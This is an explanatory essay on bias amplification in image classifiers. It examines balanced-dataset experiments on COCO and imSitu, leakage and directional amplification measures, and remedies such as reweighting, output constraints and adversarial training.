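Suppose that in the same 400 balanced photographs, a stove is visible with 80 of the 100 cooking women but only 50 of the 100 cooking men, because more of the men are cooking outdoors. A stove is also visible with 10 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men who are not cooking. A model that predicts "cooking" whenever it sees a stove is right 77.5% of the time. It predicts cooking for 45% of the women and 30% of the men.

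This gap looks much like the one that the child produced, but preventing the model from using stoves as evidence would be a poor remedy, because a stove is good evidence of cooking for everyone. The model needs other signs of cooking that appear in photographs of men. If it also learned to recognise an outdoor grill, and a grill appeared with 30 of the cooking men it had missed and in no other photograph, it would predict cooking for 45% of both groups and be more accurate. Jones and colleagues use the term *presentation disparity* for this kind of difference, in which the same condition or activity looks different in different groups.

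The group itself can also be legitimate evidence. Kavak and colleagues treat age as a confounder in predicting Alzheimer's, and their rule would forbid predictions that vary with age among people with the same diagnosis. Jones and colleagues use the link between age and Alzheimer's as an example of one that a model should keep, because age is a recognised risk factor and its relation to the disease will not disappear when a hospital starts to use the model. They would encourage the model to estimate a patient's age from the scan, and would supply the age separately if the scan did not show it clearly enough.

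They contrast this with a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. If some racial groups have less access to a dermatologist, the patients who reach the clinic may not reflect how common the disease is in each group. The data in both examples could show a higher rate of disease in one group, and no statistical test on those data alone would tell the two apart without knowledge of how the patients came to be included.

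Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link would still exist in an imagined, unbiased version of the setting where people will use the model. The link between age and Alzheimer's would, while the one created by unequal access to a clinic would not. This is a better test than asking whether the link is causal, because a link can be stable without being causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide, which is correlated with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but the tide could still be useful for predicting it.

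Jones and Glocker prove a related result about models that must not encode the protected attribute at all. If such a model is used on people like those in its training data, erasing group information it would otherwise have used always removes something relevant to the label. The erasure can be harmless only if the link between group and label is different where the model is used.

People can still disagree about age under that test, because the answer depends on what the prediction is for. If a hospital wants the most accurate estimate of who has Alzheimer's, the model should use age. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age may want a score based only on the damage visible in the brain, since a score that included age would lead the doctor to count age twice.

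## What the balanced-dataset experiments showed

Wang and colleagues trained networks on subsets of COCO and imSitu in which every label occurred about equally often with women and men. By their measure, these networks amplified gender bias as much as networks trained on the full datasets. This suggests that links between labels and gender in the training data were not the only cause of the amplification.

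Later papers, including Meister and colleagues' study of gender cues, cite this experiment as evidence that balancing a dataset is not enough. That is probably true, but the experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, mainly because of what the measure counts as bias.

### Guessing gender from a list of labels

Co-occurrence measures can't detect a new gap in balanced data, so Wang and colleagues measured leakage instead. A photograph's labels *leak* gender if someone who sees only the labels, such as "knife, spoon, vase", can guess better than chance whether the photograph shows a woman or a man. The idea comes from research on text, where *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found that demographic information leaks into the internal values of neural networks.

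In the experiment, a small neural network called the *attacker* does the guessing. *Dataset leakage* is the share of photographs for which it guesses correctly from the true labels:

$$\lambda_D=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{i}\mathbb 1\big[f(Y_i)=g_i\big]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the set of labels for photograph $i$, $g_i$ is the person's gender, $f$ is the attacker, and the bracket equals 1 when the attacker guesses correctly. *Model leakage*, $\lambda_M$, is the same quantity for a separate attacker that guesses from the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the attackers on equal numbers of women and men, so blind guessing is right 50% of the time.

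A direct comparison of the two would favour inaccurate models, because mistakes blur whatever the labels reveal about gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flip true labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions. They measure accuracy by *F1*, a score that combines how many of the true labels a model finds with how many of its predictions are right. Amplification is the difference between model leakage and the leakage of these damaged labels:

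$$\Delta=\lambda_M-\lambda_D(\text{F1})$$

On the full COCO collection, the attacker guessed gender correctly from the true labels for 67.72% of the photographs. With random errors added to the labels to match the model's F1 of 53.75, the figure fell to 60.53%. From the model's outputs it was 70.46%. The amplification is the difference between the last two figures, 9.93 points.

Measured leakage depends on how good the attacker is, so it is a lower bound. The choice of attacker seems to matter little here. When Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's size and gave it as little as a quarter of the data, model leakage on COCO stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%.

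### The balanced subsets

To build the subsets, Wang and colleagues set a limit $\alpha$ on how far the numbers of men and women could differ for any label:

$$\frac1\alpha<\frac{\text{men with the label}}{\text{women with the label}}<\alpha$$

In imSitu, where each photograph has one verb, the researchers balanced each verb by removing photographs of the more common gender. COCO is harder to balance because its photographs can contain several objects, so removing a photograph to balance "knife" can also change the counts for "spoon" and "vase". The researchers went through the objects one at a time, preferring to remove photographs with few objects, and repeated this until every object met the limit on its gender ratio. They could not balance the objects exactly, and the subset they list as $\alpha=1$ had ratios of up to 1.08.

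The networks in the table predict only objects or activities, so a gender predictor can't be the cause of the amplification. Networks that also had to predict gender amplified bias somewhat more, by 12.85 points on COCO and 21.85 on imSitu.

| Training data | Photographs | Dataset leakage | Dataset leakage at the model's F1 | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 22,826 | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
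| COCO, α = 3 | 17,474 | 62.00 | 57.50 | 67.78 | 10.28 | 52.60 |
| COCO, α = 2 | 15,473 | 56.77 | 54.72 | 64.45 | 9.73 | 51.95 |
| COCO, α = 1 | 6,156 | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, all | 24,301 | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, α = 3 | 21,143 | 68.11 | 55.98 | 75.79 | 19.81 | 37.64 |
| imSitu, α = 2 | 19,149 | 68.15 | 55.74 | 75.46 | 19.72 | 36.41 |
| imSitu, α = 1 | 14,684 | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

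Balancing brought dataset leakage close to chance, but amplification hardly moved. Wang and colleagues explain this with an argument that has four steps:

1. In the balanced data, the labels reveal almost nothing about gender.
2. The model's outputs reveal much more.
3. The model can't have learned the difference from the association between labels and gender, because balancing removed it.
4. The model therefore relies on features that nobody labelled and that go with both gender and label, such as a child in a kitchen.

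They call the last step likely, not proven, and point out that COCO has annotations for only 80 kinds of object.

The claim about the labels is well supported, but the other steps are less so. With a ratio of 1.08, an attacker who sees one object can guess correctly at most 51.9% of the time. The attacker in the experiment saw all of a photograph's labels together, so it could also have used combinations of objects, but it was still right only 53% of the time.

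### How much of the result comes from the adjustment

The finding that balancing left as much amplification as before depends on the random flipping. Without it, amplification rises from 2.7 points in the full collection to 10.1 in the balanced subset on COCO, and from 8.7 to 20.8 on imSitu. But model leakage itself fell by 7.2 points on COCO and 2.1 on imSitu, so it would be odd to conclude that balancing made things worse.

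Random flips are also a poor imitation of a model's errors. A model that misses a fork will often predict a knife, which appears in similar photographs with similar people, so the mistake preserves much of the correct label's information about gender. A random flip destroys that information. The adjusted figures for the full collections, 60.53% and 56.46%, are therefore probably lower than an unbiased model with realistic errors would produce, which would inflate the amplification measured before balancing. In the balanced COCO subset, flipping lowered dataset leakage by only 0.3 points because the labels contained little information about gender to begin with. The figure of about 10 points after balancing is therefore more reliable than the finding that amplification was nearly the same before balancing.

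### A smaller dataset and a weaker model

Balancing COCO meant discarding 73% of the training photographs, and F1 fell by almost 11 points. The training set became smaller as well as more balanced. A network with less data may rely more on whatever is easy to detect, which could have cancelled some of the benefit of balancing. The obvious control is a network trained on 6,156 photographs with the original gender skew. If it leaked much more than the balanced network, balancing would have helped.

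A later experiment comes close to that control. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, balanced COCO in two ways, by discarding photographs of the more common gender (sub-sampling) and by drawing the rarer combinations more often (over-sampling). They measured how much more the outputs leaked than the original labels, for three kinds of network:

| Training data | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
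|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Balanced by sub-sampling | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Balanced by over-sampling | 9.7 | 10.5 | 13.7 |

Sub-sampling changed little in two of the three networks, much as Wang and colleagues had found. Over-sampling, which keeps all the photographs, reduced leakage by about a quarter in each. Hirota and colleagues suggest that sub-sampling removes so much variety that the network relies more on the remaining features. The original experiment therefore probably understates what balancing can do, although most of the leakage remained even with over-sampling.

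### Scores and yes-or-no answers

The two leakage figures also come from different kinds of input. For dataset leakage, the attacker receives yes-or-no labels, while for model leakage it receives the model's *logits*, the continuous scores that are later turned into yes-or-no predictions. For each imSitu photograph, the attacker therefore gets a single verb when measuring dataset leakage and scores for all 211 verbs when measuring model leakage.

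An invented example shows why this matters. A model predicts "cooking" whenever its score is above zero, and half of the women and half of the men in the photographs are cooking:

| | Cooking | Not cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Score for women | 3 | −2 |
| Score for men | 2 | −3 |

Every yes-or-no prediction is correct, and the model predicts cooking for exactly half of each group, so there is no amplification under the usual definition. But an attacker can learn that scores of 3 and −2 mean a woman and scores of 2 and −3 mean a man. Model leakage is 100% and dataset leakage is 50%, so amplification measured by leakage is 50 points, the largest value possible.

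(The scores could still matter. An image search that ranks photographs by their score for "cooking" would list every woman who is cooking before the first man.)

Leakage therefore shows that someone could recover gender from the outputs, but not that the model assigns too many women to "cooking". A leakage of 10.37 points does not mean a 10-point gap in predicted rates. Wang and Russakovsky also point out that leakage draws on many labels at once, so it can't identify which ones are responsible. Lower leakage need not mean less bias in the result either. In a particle physics study, *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (2026), leakage fell substantially in six comparisons, but in three of them the largest bias in the final estimates did not shrink.

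The evidence conflicts on whether an attacker that sees only yes-or-no predictions would still find an excess. Hirota and colleagues describe their attacker's input as a set of objects, which suggests yes-or-no predictions, and found a lot of leakage after balancing. But Tokas and colleagues recomputed leakage amplification on a balanced COCO subset of the same size, with 3,078 photographs of each gender, and got 0.0006 for one network and 0.0012 for another.

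Tokas and colleagues scored the attacker by the inverse of its *cross-entropy*, an error measure that penalises confident wrong guesses most, so those figures are not percentages. As a rough conversion, if an attacker's probabilities are accurate, going from 52.85% to 63.22% correct raises the inverse cross-entropy by about 0.07, over a hundred times the first of those figures. The recomputation therefore seems not to have reproduced the effect. This isn't decisive, because Tokas and colleagues kept only 12 kinds of object, which gave the attacker far less information.

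### Where else the excess could come from

The model could not have learned to associate knives or cooking with women from the balanced subsets. But Wang and colleagues evaluated every model on the original test split, where those associations remain.

In the imSitu rows, dataset leakage stays at 68% until the last balancing step, then drops to 54%. This is probably because an attacker given a single verb only has to learn which gender is more common with it, and it can learn that as well from a training ratio just under 2 as from a ratio of 5. The test photographs keep their full skew, so the attacker's accuracy doesn't fall until balancing removes the remaining evidence of which gender is more common.

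The choice of attacker could also have reintroduced the association. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each attacker that did best on validation photographs, which also had the original proportions. The effect is probably small, because attackers chosen the same way scored only 53% to 54% from the labels.

A more serious alternative is that the outputs carry traces of gender that don't help the prediction. Wang and colleagues started with copies of ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adjusted them to the new task in small steps. Such a network responds to hair and clothing, among thousands of other things. Each of its scores is a weighted sum of these responses, so it will usually vary a little with gender, whether or not gender helps to predict the label. An attacker with dozens of scores can add up these traces. The early layers of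 Bender and colleagues' networks also kept traces of the scanner, with no notable effect on the predictions.

The child in the kitchen is a different mechanism, because it changes who gets which label. Leakage can't tell the two apart.

Wang and colleagues' tests with hidden people suggest that about half of the amplification depends on seeing the person and the rest comes from the surroundings. On the full COCO collection, blacking out faces reduced amplification only from 9.93 to 9.29 points, while blacking out a rectangle around each person reduced it to 5.29. On imSitu, rectangles reduced it from 20.47 to 10.08. The split is only approximate because the rectangles also covered objects and made the models much less accurate.

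### Balancing more than the labels

If unlabelled features cause the excess, balancing them as well should reduce it. Two studies have tried this without having to name the features.

In *RealPatch*, Romiti, Inskip and colleagues (2022) used *matching*, a standard technique in medicine and the social sciences for making groups comparable. For each photograph in imSitu, they looked for the most similar photograph of a person of the other gender and built a new training set from the pairs. They judged similarity by 1,024 values that a pretrained network computes from the whole image, so a match could reflect the lighting or the room as well as the activity. The averages for women and men were close on 327 of the 1,024 values before matching and on 992 afterwards.

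| imSitu training data | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.35 | 76.79 | 41.12 |
| Balanced by label | 53.99 | 74.83 | 34.63 |
| Matched on visual features | 55.13 | 68.76 | 38.74 |

(Mean average precision is a measure of accuracy, and higher is better.) Matching left the labels about as uninformative as label balancing did but removed four times as much model leakage, as the unlabelled-feature explanation predicts. The two methods weren't tested under the same conditions, because Romiti and colleagues took the label-balancing figures from the earlier paper. Matching also discarded no photographs, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

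Hirota and colleagues went further by editing COCO photographs to balance them. They erased the people and used an image generator to paint a woman into one copy and a man into another. Every kitchen, sports field and colour scheme then appeared equally often with both genders, whether or not the dataset labelled it. To avoid adding the generator's gender biases, they made 30 versions of each photograph per gender and kept the one that best preserved the original objects and colours.

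Networks trained only on the repainted photographs leaked 7.5, 8.4 and 8.2 points more than the original labels, compared with 13.4, 14.3 and 18.2 for the full collection. Precision barely fell. The best evidence that surroundings matter is that this excess leakage dropped by 41% to 55% when they no longer differed by gender. Since surroundings include the labelled objects, the fairer comparison is with over-sampling, which already balances those objects. Compared with over-sampling, leakage fell by about 2 points for two of the networks and 5.5 for the third. A good deal of leakage remained even though surroundings such as a child or a grassy field could no longer have indicated gender in training. Imperfect repainting may account for some of it, and incidental traces of gender could account for more.

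The same study contains a clear case of a model using an unlabelled feature that balancing had created. In a second version of the training set, Hirota and colleagues kept the real photographs and added only the missing counterpart to each. Labels and backgrounds were again balanced. However, COCO has more men than women, so most of the repainted people they added were women, and faint traces of the image generator became correlated with being a woman.

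To test whether the networks' predictions depended on repainting, Hirota and colleagues repainted a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. A ResNet-50 trained on the mixed set predicted 3.7 men for every woman on the original photographs and 1.5 on the repainted ones. For a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted photographs, the ratio went from 1.9 to 1.8. This is stronger evidence than any leakage score because the researchers changed the suspected feature and measured how the predictions changed, but it covers predictions of gender, not of objects.

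### A directional version of leakage

Leakage works on balanced data but merges the two directions of influence. Tokas and colleagues designed *Directional Predictability Amplification* (DPA) to keep them apart. For the direction from group to label, one attacker guesses the true labels $T$ from a person's group $A$, and another guesses the model's predictions $\hat T$ from the same information. A quality function $Q$, such as accuracy, scores each of them:

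$$\Psi^D=Q\big(f(A),T\big),\qquad \Psi^M=Q\big(\hat f(A),\hat T\big),\qquad \text{DPA}_{A\to T}=\frac{\Psi^M-\Psi^D}{\Psi^M+\Psi^D}$$

To measure the opposite direction, the attackers use the true labels to predict either the true group or the group the model predicted. As in the earlier measure, some of the true values are first flipped at random so that they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions.

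Dividing by the sum keeps the score between −1 and 1 and gives an increase of a given size more weight when the data had little bias. An increase in $\Psi$ from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, and one from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. Tokas and colleagues argue that a model that introduces bias into clean data is more worrying than one that adds the same amount to biased data. They also found that the score depended less on the choice of attacker than a plain difference did. In practice, $\Psi$ does not start at zero, because with two equal groups an attacker with no useful information is still right half of the time.

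DPA also defines an unbiased dataset differently. Tokas and colleagues give the example of a firm that hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women. The data is unbiased under Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure because the hiring rates are equal, but biased under DPA because the four combinations of gender and outcome are unequal in size. The researchers recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure for such cases.

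Even on balanced data, a model that over-predicts a label equally for everyone gets a positive DPA score for bias. Suppose half of the women and half of the men in a set of photographs are painting, and a model predicts painting for 75% of each group, so there is no gap between the groups. An attacker that always guesses "painting" matches 75% of the model's predictions but only 50% of the true labels, so DPA is $0.25/1.25=0.2$.

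### The masking experiment

To test DPA, Tokas and colleagues adapted Wang and Russakovsky's masking experiment on COCO, in which label-to-attribute amplification should rise as less of the person is visible. As an independent check, they estimated what share of the evidence for each gender prediction came from pixels outside the person. These are the results for a ViT, a type of image network:

| | Original | Person partly masked | Outline masked | Rectangle masked |
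|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unbalanced subset** | | | | |
| Evidence from outside the person | 0.383 | 0.433 | 0.446 | 0.525 |
| DPA | −0.015 | 0.137 | 0.602 | 0.809 |
| Directional measure | −0.023 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.060 |
| Multi-attribute measure | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.361 | 0.561 |
| Leakage amplification | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
| **Balanced subset** | | | | |
| Evidence from outside the person | 0.457 | 0.468 | 0.483 | 0.493 |
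| DPA | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Directional measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multi-attribute measure | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Leakage amplification | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

DPA rises with the check in both subsets. Tokas and colleagues conclude that only DPA is reliable on balanced data, and that the network had picked up bias from unlabelled objects. In one photograph from the balanced subset, the network's attention moved from the hidden person to a pair of skis. COCO does label skis, but they were unlabelled here because the experiment kept only 12 kinds of object.

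The large DPA scores on unbalanced data probably arose because the network gave almost every photograph the same gender, which is a simpler explanation than stereotypes. A score of 0.809 means that $\Psi^M$ was more than nine times $\Psi^D$. The quality function was again the inverse cross-entropy, and for an attacker given 12 object labels, such a score is hard to reach unless the gender predictions were nearly all the same. The rest of the column fits this explanation, since the multi-attribute measure shows an average shift of 56 points, while the directional measure, in which opposite shifts cancel, shows only 6. A network that defaults to one gender when the person is hidden would produce this pattern, and DPA would count it as bias even if the objects had no influence.

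The scores also work poorly for comparing models, which is one of the uses Tokas and colleagues propose for them. They repeated the test with VGG16, an older network. On balanced data, it drew between 63% and 81% of its evidence from outside the person, more than the ViT did, yet its DPA scores were about a tenth as large, from 0.002 to 0.010.

In their most controlled test, they planted an unlabelled feature in photographs with and without a sink, balanced by gender. They set a single pixel to a fixed value in some of the photographs, slightly more often in those of men with a sink and women without one. The network learned to use the pixel. It was right about 55% of the time on test photographs without the altered pixel and 71% to 75% of the time on those with it. As the difference between the genders in how often the pixel was set grew from 5 to 20 points, DPA rose from 0.083 to 0.138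 while leakage amplification stayed at zero. (The paper states that only DPA rose, but its table shows the multi-attribute measure rising steadily too.) The test confirms that a network can exploit an unlabelled feature in data with balanced labels, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary photographs contain such features or how strongly networks use them.

DPA also has the problem with random flips. For the COMPAS decision tree, whose predictions weakened the associations between race and reoffending, DPA gave a positive score of 0.063. The tree predicted race correctly only about 69% of the time, so Tokas and colleagues flipped 31% of the true race labels, which weakened the reference association more than the tree had. They defend the positive score by arguing that the apparent reduction came from the tree's inaccuracy. Whether inaccuracy explains the reduction is a reasonable question,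 but it is different from whether the people who receive the model's predictions will see a stronger association than the data contain.

Finally, DPA combines all groups and labels into one number per direction. If a model exaggerates the link between women and cooking but weakens the one between men and gardening, the two effects can cancel out. Tokas and colleagues leave a breakdown by group and label pair to future work. A developer who wants to know about women and cooking still has to compare how often the model predicts cooking for women and for men.

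## Balancing, reweighting and removing group cues

A developer who finds that a model amplifies bias can change the training data, the training procedure or the outputs. Each remedy addresses only some causes of amplification. For instance, balancing a dataset by gender stops gender from predicting the label but does not remove unlabelled cues, such as a child in the kitchen.

### Weighting instead of discarding

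The balanced datasets in the COCO and imSitu experiments came from discarding photographs. A developer can keep every photograph and still get the same balance by giving some of them more influence on training. Schrouff and colleagues define a jointly balanced dataset as one in which an example with label $t$ from group $a$ has the weight

$$w(t,a)=\frac{P(t)\,P(a)}{P(t,a)}.$$

In the painting example, half of the 80 people are painting, half are women, and 30 are women painting. Each of those 30 photographs gets a weight of 0.25/0.375, or two thirds, and each of the 10 photographs of men painting gets a weight of 2. Each set then counts as 20 photographs.

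Do and colleagues use $1/P(t\mid a)$ instead, the inverse of the probability of the label given the biasing attribute. The weights are then 1.33 for women painting and 4 for men painting. The ratio is still three to one, so this also removes the association. The first formula preserves the label's base rate, while the second makes every label equally common within each group. A model trained with the second formula to detect an object found in 1% of photographs would be trained as if half of them contained it, and its predicted probabilities would need correcting before use.

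Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting* and use it to estimate the effect of a treatment when a confounder influences who receives it. They give more weight to patients who received a treatment that similar patients rarely get, which makes treated and untreated patients comparable. In Do and colleagues' version, the features that define the label take the place of the treatment, and the biasing attribute is the confounder. The method therefore assumes that there is no other confounder and that every label occurs at least occasionally in every group, since a combination with no examples has nothing to reweight.

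Weighting does affect the excess that comes from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, because gender no longer helps the model predict the label. The best classifier then uses the same threshold for everyone. If the averages for painters and non-painters are two standard deviations apart, it predicts a gender gap of 34 percentage points, compared with 57 without weighting and 50 in the data. Its accuracy on people like those in the original data falls from 87.3% to 84.1%. Balancing therefore does not restore the true gap, and a developer who wants predictions to match it needs another remedy.

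The weights become extreme when an association is nearly complete. If 99.5% of the examples fit the pattern, each exception needs about 0.995/0.005 ≈ 200 times the weight of an ordinary example. Do and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind and measured their accuracy on test data without the association:

| | Digits, linked to background colour | Objects, linked to a type of image damage | Hair colour, linked to gender |
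|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.2% | 28.0% | 77.4% |
| Drawing exceptions more often | 96.2% | 31.0% | 78.5% |
| Multiplying the errors on exceptions | 96.2% | 36.5% | 86.5% |
| Adjusting the outputs during training | 97.4% | 45.5% | 87.7% |

In theory, drawing exceptions more often is equivalent to multiplying their errors. In practice, a network that sees the same few exceptions repeatedly has less varied data to learn from, and its accuracy on the damaged objects rose early in training and then declined. Bias Balancing, the method in the last row, leaves examples unweighted. During training, it multiplies the network's probability for each label by that label's frequency in the group, so the network does not have to learn this frequency itself.

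### When balancing is enough

Schrouff and colleagues worked out when training on balanced data gives a model free of the unwanted dependence. They separate the features that belong to the label from everything else in the input, and require two things of the balanced data:

1. Among examples with the same label, the label's own features do not vary with the group.
2. Once those features are known, nothing else in the input says more about the label.

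If both conditions hold, the best model for the balanced data has the same expected error no matter how strongly label and group are associated where people use it, and no other model does better. The stove that appears more often with women who cook violates the first, and the child in the kitchen violates the second.

They tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to classify as small or large. A band of red or blue noise at the top of the image served as the attribute. The accuracies are for test data without the association:

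| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, with a second mark still linked to the label | 76.9% | 55.5% |
| Balanced, with a colour that depends on both label and attribute | 67.2% | 0.0% |

In the last row, one of the colours appeared whenever the label or the attribute had the value 1. With all four combinations equally common, a model that follows the colour is right about three of them, or 75% of the training data. It is always wrong about the fourth, which explains the zero. The colour still predicted the label even though the label and the attribute were perfectly balanced.

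Balancing is also less suitable when the input causes the label. The text of an online review, for example, determines whether readers find it helpful, whereas a photograph's content is determined by what the person in it is doing. Choosing reviews by their helpfulness rating can then create a selection effect that links the real qualities of the text to the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues planted an artificial attribute in Amazon reviews and compared joint balancing with only making both ratings equally common. Joint balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 9% to 40% but lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 66% to 57%.

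The same selection effect can make balancing work against another remedy, a penalty on predictions that vary with the attribute. The penalty made the review model more robust when it was trained on the original data. On the balanced data, medium penalties made it less robust, because some of the text's real qualities were now correlated with the attribute and the penalty suppressed them too.

A developer rarely knows in advance which condition fails. For hair colour in CelebA, balancing by gender raised accuracy in the worst group from 31% to 67%, and starting from a pretrained network raised it to 73%, still well below the overall accuracy of 87%. After also trying the penalty, Schrouff and colleagues concluded that the remaining gap was most likely due to another confounder, perhaps an unrecorded one.

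### Simple balancing against complicated methods

Where the spurious feature has a label, simple balancing does well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared it with more elaborate methods on four standard tests. These were hair colour in CelebA, birds on land or water, pairs of sentences in which words such as "never" suggest a contradiction, and online comments in which the mention of a social group suggests toxicity. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, and each "group" is a combination of label and attribute:

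| Training method | Hair | Birds | Sentences | Comments | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 39 |
| Equal weight for each label | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 39 |
| Equal weight for each group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 33 |
| Equal group sizes, by discarding examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 39 |

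Group DRO, the strongest of the elaborate methods, keeps shifting weight during training to whichever group has the largest error. It was clearly better only on the sentence data.

Discarding examples worked even though it removed 97% of the CelebA photographs, leaving 5,548. When Wang and colleagues discarded COCO photographs to balance the data, they kept a similar number, 6,156, but F1 fell by almost 11 points. Their network had to learn dozens of objects from those photographs instead of one hair colour. The number of examples left for each label probably matters more than the share discarded.

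Weighting had a different weakness. In a synthetic example with 1,200 noise features, Idrissi and colleagues found that a weighted model did well only if they stopped training at the right moment. With that many features, a model can memorise the few heavily weighted exceptions and still use the spurious feature for everything else.

Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. Accuracy in the worst group fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, when the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy. None of these figures measures amplification directly. A model can improve in its worst group and still predict a label too often for women, so a developer has to compare the predicted rates as well.

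### Constraining the predictions as a whole

Zhao and colleagues corrected the predictions without changing the data or the trained model. Their method, *Reducing Bias Amplification*, requires each group's share of the predictions for a label to stay within 5 percentage points of its share in the training data. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training data, so they must be at least 28% of the predicted cooks.

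Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model finds 100 photographs of cooking and calls 16 of the cooks men. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It counts the shortfall, which is 12 men.
2. It multiplies the shortfall by a step size of 0.1 and adds the result, 1.2, to a penalty $\lambda$ that starts at zero.
3. It raises the score of "man cooking" by $0.72\lambda$ in every photograph and lowers the score of "woman cooking" by $0.28\lambda$, which moves the two scores closer by $\lambda$.
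4. The model picks the best answer for each photograph again, and the algorithm returns to the first step, for up to 100 rounds.

The answer changes from "woman" to "man" in photographs where the score for "woman" was higher by less than 1.2. Because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, the model gave "woman" at most 3.3 times the probability of "man" in these photographs. If too many answers change, the penalty shrinks in the next round.

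On the test photographs, the method cut average amplification by 47.5% for objects in COCO (0.040 to 0.021) and by 40.5% for verbs in imSitu (0.042 to 0.025). Accuracy fell by at most 0.13 points. But the algorithm often fell short of its targets. Men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, and 102 of the 212 verbs were still outside the permitted range, compared with 149 before. The method also needs a large batch of photographs at once, so it cannot correct predictions one at a time.

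When Wang and colleagues applied the same correction to the same type of model on COCO, amplification measured by leakage rose slightly, from 12.85 to 13.15 points. The two measures give different results because the correction mostly changes the predicted gender, which leakage ignores. For example, the correction can bring men's share of the people with keyboards back to the target by changing the predicted gender in doubtful photographs, without changing any predicted keyboards. The leakage attacker guesses a person's true gender from the predicted objects, which stay much the same. Where the correction does alter an object's score, it makes the same adjustment in every photograph, and an attacker trained on the corrected outputs can learn to allow for that.

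(The small rise means little. Accuracy fell slightly, which lowered the reference leakage by 0.19 points, and that accounts for most of the 0.30.)

The correction therefore suits someone who publishes counts of men and women by activity, but keyboard detection still depends just as much on whether a man or a woman is sitting at the keyboard.

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, propose a simpler correction that works on one image at a time. (The first author is Zeyu Wang, not the Tianlu Wang of the leakage study.) Their network gives a probability for every combination of label and group, and they multiply each probability by the ratio of that combination's desired frequency to its training frequency. If the desired frequencies make label and group independent and keep their base rates the same, the ratio equals the balancing weight $w(t,a)$, applied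 to the outputs instead of the training examples.

They tested remedies by training models on 50,000 small images of ten kinds of object. For five kinds, 95% of the training images were in colour, and for the other five, 95% were in grey. The test images were half colour and half grey for every kind. Ordinary training reached 88.5% accuracy, Zhao and colleagues' constraints 88.6%, and the simpler correction 90.3%.

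### Training against a critic

Correcting outputs and balancing labels both leave unlabelled features in place. *Adversarial training* is meant to remove them without anyone having to name them. Tianlu Wang and colleagues attached a second network, the *critic*, to the internal values of their image model and trained it to guess the person's gender. The image model trains at the same time to minimise

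$$L_{\text{label}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{critic}},$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is its own error, $L_{\text{critic}}$ is the critic's error and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The image model does better when it recognises the objects and the critic fails. If a child in the kitchen helps the critic guess gender, the image model has a reason to stop representing the child, whether or not the dataset labels children.

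They compared this with hiding the people, using leakage as the measure:

| | COCO: amplification | COCO: F1 | imSitu: amplification | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Person's outline blacked out | 5.96 | 48.72 | – | – |
| Rectangle around the person blacked out | 5.29 | 41.81 | 10.08 | 22.75 |
| Adversarial training | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
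| Balanced data | 10.37 | 42.89 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| Balanced data and adversarial training | 2.51 | 38.98 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

Adversarial training reduced amplification more than blacking people out did, and it lowered F1 by only 1.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on imSitu. Blacking a person out with a rectangle also hides the objects they are holding, whereas the critic penalises only information that reveals gender. On COCO, amplification was lowest, at 4.57, with the critic on the last convolutional layer, compared with 6.54 with it on an earlier layer and 8.02 when the method altered the image itself.

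These results are weaker evidence about predicted labels than they seem. The method trains the model to make a network worse at predicting gender, and leakage then measures how accurately another such network predicts it. Some of the reduction in leakage may come from removing incidental traces of gender that never affected who got which label. The comparison does not include how often the model predicts each label for women and for men.

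Zeyu Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on their colour and grey images. Two versions of adversarial training reached 83.8% and 84.1% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for ordinary training. Their predictions were also more skewed, with a measure based on how unevenly each predicted label was split between colour and grey rising from 0.074 to 0.101 and 0.094.

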